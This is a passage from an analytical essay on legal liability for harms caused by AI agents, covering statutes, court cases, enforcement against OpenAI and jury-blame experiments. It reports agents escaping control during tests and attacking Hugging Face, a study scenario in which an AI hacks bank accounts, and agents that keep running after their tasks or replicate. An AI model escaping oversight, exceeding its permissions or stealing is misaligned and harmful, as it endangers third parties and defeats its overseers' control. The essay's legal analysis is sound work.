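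Moffatt v. Air Canada was decided on negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline was careless and that he had reasonably relied on the chatbot's statement. People often cite the case more broadly, as if companies always answer for their AI. Air Canada gave the tribunal very little evidence about how the chatbot worked, and a company with good test records might have defended itself better. The tribunal decides small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Still, the case is a good guide to how a court might respond to the argument that the software acted on its own behalf.

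### What recent statutes change

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still dispute causation, show that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame somebody else. In California, the retailer could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that no reasonable retailer would have expected two former spouses with the same surname to have cases open at once.

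Anita Srinivasan observes that the statute assumes a simple chain in which a developer builds a system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it. If a retailer's agent hires another company's agent during a task, the statute still stops each company from blaming the software, but it does not help the customer find out which company made the mistake.

Colorado's 2026 law, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. As Nguyen and colleagues summarise it, the rule applies only to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law about consequential decisions materially influenced by covered automated technology. A rejected job applicant might use it, but the customer whose address leaked could not, because nobody discriminated against her.

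The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects even without proof of carelessness. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release, and the manufacturer generally remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim full compensation from any one of them.

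The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can make a similar presumption if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

But the Directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals, chiefly injury, damaged property and lost data. A person might have a claim if a personal agent erased their family photographs. PocketOS would have no claim, because it is a company and used its database for business. The customer could not recover her moving costs if she had lost only her privacy, though she might if she had suffered a medically recognised psychological injury. The retailer would usually not count as a manufacturer unless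 it had built or substantially changed the agent.

She would do better under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. It entitles people to compensation when an organisation breaks its rules on personal data, unless the organisation proves that it was in no way responsible.

### Enforcement by governments

Governments can act even if no victim sues. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance (an interference with rights that a community shares). It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

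The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. If the state can prove that, it has strong evidence of what OpenAI should have known.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The attorney general also complains that subpoenas yielded mostly public material and redacted messages. If a state government has trouble getting records, a customer with a $9,000 claim will have more trouble getting them.

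OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published. The fact that other labs have the same problem could help OpenAI by showing that the problem is hard to solve, but it also makes the danger more foreseeable.

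The case has only begun, and no court has ruled on the allegations. The state wants orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. For 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the orders could matter much more. The total would be far larger if the court counted each misled customer as a violation.

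The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has taken a similar position. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports on remarks by its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Ferguson wanted to apply existing law before writing new laws, and he criticised descriptions of agents as if they were people, which he saw as an attempt to shield companies. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

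That comparison fits a person who orders an agent to commit fraud, but it fits a delegation failure less well because the tool has done something nobody told it to do. Ferguson's conclusion can still be right because the company chose the tool and gave it access.

Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan thinks this creates a de facto federal standard under which companies need permanent logs of who authorised each task, with what permissions and limits. Keeping such logs is sensible, but a chairman's remark at an event is not a rule. The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which may show what records it expects. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act.

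Criminal law is a poorer fit. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that American hacking laws do not extend easily to agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies only when a person intentionally accesses a computer. OpenAI intended its agents to practise hacking in a test, which is different from intending them to enter Hugging Face. Ohm agreed that agents' actions are not independent of their creators, but that connection does not establish the intent the statute requires.

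### Ordinary mistakes and loss of control

Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, distinguishes agents' ordinary mistakes, many of which the law can handle, from the harder questions that arise when delegation becomes loss of control. The misdirected email is an ordinary mistake because the retailer could restrict or stop the agent at any time. Courts have long dealt with companies that send private information to the wrong person.

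Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard propose classifying AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether a person or organisation controls them and can answer for them. Their proposal borrows from medieval English law on animals. An agent may meet only part of the second criterion, because it can escape its owner's control while the owner remains easy to identify. The examples below come from Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026) and from an interview with Weinstock in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

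| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian, such as Air Canada's chatbot. The owner compensates anyone harmed | Fox, such as a free model that thousands of people have modified. Largely tolerated, with liability for malicious or extremely careless creators |
| **More dangerous** | Pit bull, such as an AI system that prioritises emergency patients. Closer regulation, and the owner can be liable | Wolf, such as a future network of agents that earn money and create more agents. There may be nobody to sue |

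The refund agent has a clear owner. Weinstock considers agents much more dangerous when they have access to money, so the refund agent's danger is probably somewhere between a Pomeranian's and a pit bull's, depending on the limits the retailer sets.

The hardest part of assigning liability is deciding when an agent has no owner. Weinstock's example of a fox matches the MJ Rathbun case, but that agent had an operator all along. Farrar presents the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, although OpenAI is known to have run the test and California has sued it. A pit bull that has jumped the fence would be a better comparison, because it still has an owner. Treating an agent as ownerless because a company lost control of it would give the most careless companies the best defence against liability.

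Some agents might still have no connection to a principal. Weinstock imagines thousands of layers of agents reporting to one another until all of them lose that connection. He also compares agents that keep running after their task has ended to stray dogs. One of his remedies resembles a register. A bank's website could refuse any agent without the equivalent of a collar identifying its owner.

The proposal could usefully borrow from a later rule of English common law. Someone who kept a wild animal such as a bear was liable for the harm it did, however careful they had been, but a dog's owner was liable only after learning that this particular dog was dangerous. Under that rule, the retailer would have become liable for customer mix-ups when it read the test result, at the latest.

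Weinstock notes that several academics have suggested some form of legal personhood for AI, perhaps similar to incorporation, so that agents could sue and be sued. Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, in a paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations and temple idols have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. Rajagopalan's argument is strong because even if the refund agent were a legal person and the customer could sue it, the customer would still need someone with $9,000 to pay her.

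### Whom people blame

In the United States, juries often decide how to divide fault, so their intuitions affect who pays. Nguyen and colleagues tested such intuitions with 199 Americans recruited online. Each participant judged two of four stories, about a fake kidnapping, a harmful diet plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. They divided it again after being told that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault.

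Of the 190 people whose answers passed the checks in both stories, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one. They blamed it most often for the leaked manuscript and the deleted data, the two stories in which the deployer had helped cause the harm. People who attributed more planning or feeling to the AI systems they used were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

The AI's share then had to go somewhere. Suppose jurors start with 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. Three participants did exactly this for the leaked manuscript, but they revised it differently:

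| | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Everyone's share rises in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Blame moves away from the deployer | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If the deployer should answer for its AI, the second and third rows count as cases where blame shifted to the victim or user. This happened in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%). If a proportional increase is acceptable, only the third row counts, and the figure falls to 26 of 95 (27%).

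The 27% is the better evidence that people move blame towards victims and users, because a juror who only rescales the shares leaves their relative blame unchanged. But the larger figure matters for compensation. In a state that reduces compensation in proportion to fault, a customer whose share rises from 10% to 25% loses another $1,350 of a $9,000 claim. The users in these stories are in much the same position as employees in a moral crumple zone.

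The study has important limits. It had no control group that divided the fault twice without being told that the AI could not bear any, so some of the changes may have happened because participants reconsidered. Participants read short descriptions and decided without hearing lawyers' arguments or talking with other jurors. The researchers also left out the developer, reasoning that it and the deployer could settle their shares by contract.

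*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments in which a user gave an AI system a task and the system stole money by hacking bank accounts. The researchers varied how much the AI decided for itself, and British and American participants rated each party, including the developer, from 0 to 100.

| What the user decided | AI: cause | User: cause | AI: blame | User: blame |
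|---|---|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| To make money, with the method left to the AI | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| Neither the goal nor the method | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

People blamed the user much less when the AI chose the method, as most agents do. Having the AI choose the goal as well made little further difference. People blamed a human more than an AI for the same choice. When the AI set the goal of making money and a person decided to hack, the person's blame rating was about 94. With the roles reversed, the AI's rating was 74.

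The fourth experiment added a developer that had either ignored a warning from its security tests or never run the tests. Participants considered the developer a major cause, even though it was far removed from the theft. When the AI had chosen to hack, they rated the developer about as causal as the AI. With the developer added, participants rated the user as less causal but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

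This is evidence against the idea that people blame only the machine once it acts for itself. However, the developer had been careless in both versions, so the experiment does not show whether people would blame a developer that had tested its model properly. All five experiments also used variations on one story about bank theft, and people rated each party separately instead of dividing a fixed amount of fault.

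In their fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Where the AI had chosen the method, the user's blame was 28, down from 50 in the earlier group that had read about a single system. A defendant's lawyer could use this at trial by describing an agent as a long list of components, while the victim's lawyer would do better to ask who connected them.

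### Who should pay first

The law could make the deployer pay for harm to outsiders whether or not the deployer was careless, or it could divide liability by fault. Suppose a jury puts 50% of the fault for the misdirected email on the retailer, 40% on the developer and 10% on the customer, who might have used a different email address. The developer is abroad, and the customer cannot collect anything from it.

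| Rule | What she receives |
|---|---|
| Each company pays only its own share | $4,500 |
| Joint and several liability: she can claim both companies' shares from either | $8,100 |
| Strict liability for the deployer | $8,100, or $9,000 if the law ignores her own share |
| Contributory negligence: any fault of her own bars the claim | Nothing |

Nguyen and colleagues favour joint and several liability for deployers and users who fail to take reasonable care. Under such a rule, sympathetic jurors might invent a little fault to make a rich company pay everything. To test this, the researchers told some participants about rules under which a small change in fault across a threshold greatly changes the payment. These participants crossed the threshold in only 10 of 258 judgments (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among those who had not heard of the rule. A combined analysis did find a small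 shift of 3.9 percentage points in victims' favour. The proposal would not help when blame moves from the AI to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments. The customer would also still have to prove that somebody was careless.

The biggest advantage of strict liability for the deployer is that victims can prove their claims more easily. The customer can obtain the email and show the loss it caused her. A fault-based claim might fail without evidence of the test in which the agent mixed up 4 of 300 customers, and she knows nothing about that test.

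This difficulty also weakens the retailer's reason to prevent harm. Suppose the agent sends 1,200 emails a day, and one in 100,000 causes a $9,000 loss like hers. That is about 4.4 cases a year, costing customers $39,420. A program that checks names against account numbers would cost $15,000 a year and prevent half of them. If the retailer has to pay for every case, the program saves it $19,710 a year in compensation, which is more than the program costs. If only one customer in four can prove carelessness, the program saves it less than $5,000, so the retailer has no financial reason to install it, even though customers would be better off.

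The retailer cannot prevent every harm, because it cannot retrain the model. The 2024 paper *Position* treats who can best prevent a harm as central to liability for AI agents, and argues that research on AI systems can identify reasonable precautions for developers. If only the deployer had to pay, the developer would have too little reason to take these precautions, especially if the deployer is too small to negotiate compensation.

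Companies can usually insure themselves and spread the cost over their customers, but a person who has just had to move house cannot. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court made this argument for strict product liability in 1944. Research ICT Africa would hold service providers liable because they are often best placed to pay compensation. But some deployers are individuals, who may have no insurance or savings.

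When an agent harms outsiders, the business that deployed it should probably pay first and then recover part of the money from the developer according to fault. The customer would get her $9,000 from a company she already knows, and the retailer and the developer, which have the logs and the lawyers, would argue over how to divide the loss. The developer might have to repay most of the money if it had hidden the agent's known tendency to confuse customers, but probably little if the retailer had only ignored its own test. The law should prevent contracts from removing this right to recover, because developers would otherwise exclude it in their standard terms.

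Strict liability still needs a definition of a wrong, or the retailer would owe money to every customer who disliked a decision. The employer-style test would work well here. Under that test, the retailer is liable for an agent's action if it would be liable for a clerk who did the same thing. It would clearly be liable for sending a woman's new address to her former husband, but not for refusing a refund after the deadline. The test is less useful for someone whom an agent rejects for a job or a loan, because it is hard to tell from one refusal whether the system treated other people better. That person would still need access to the company's records.

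Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that heavier liability could slow small companies, and strict liability would burden them more than the fault-based rule they propose. Insurance would help if insurers charged less for agents with narrow permissions and good logs. For individuals, a fault-based rule seems fairer, at least while few can buy such insurance. Lawmakers could make an exception for individuals who give an agent access to other people's money or private data, and require them to get insurance first, as many countries do for drivers.
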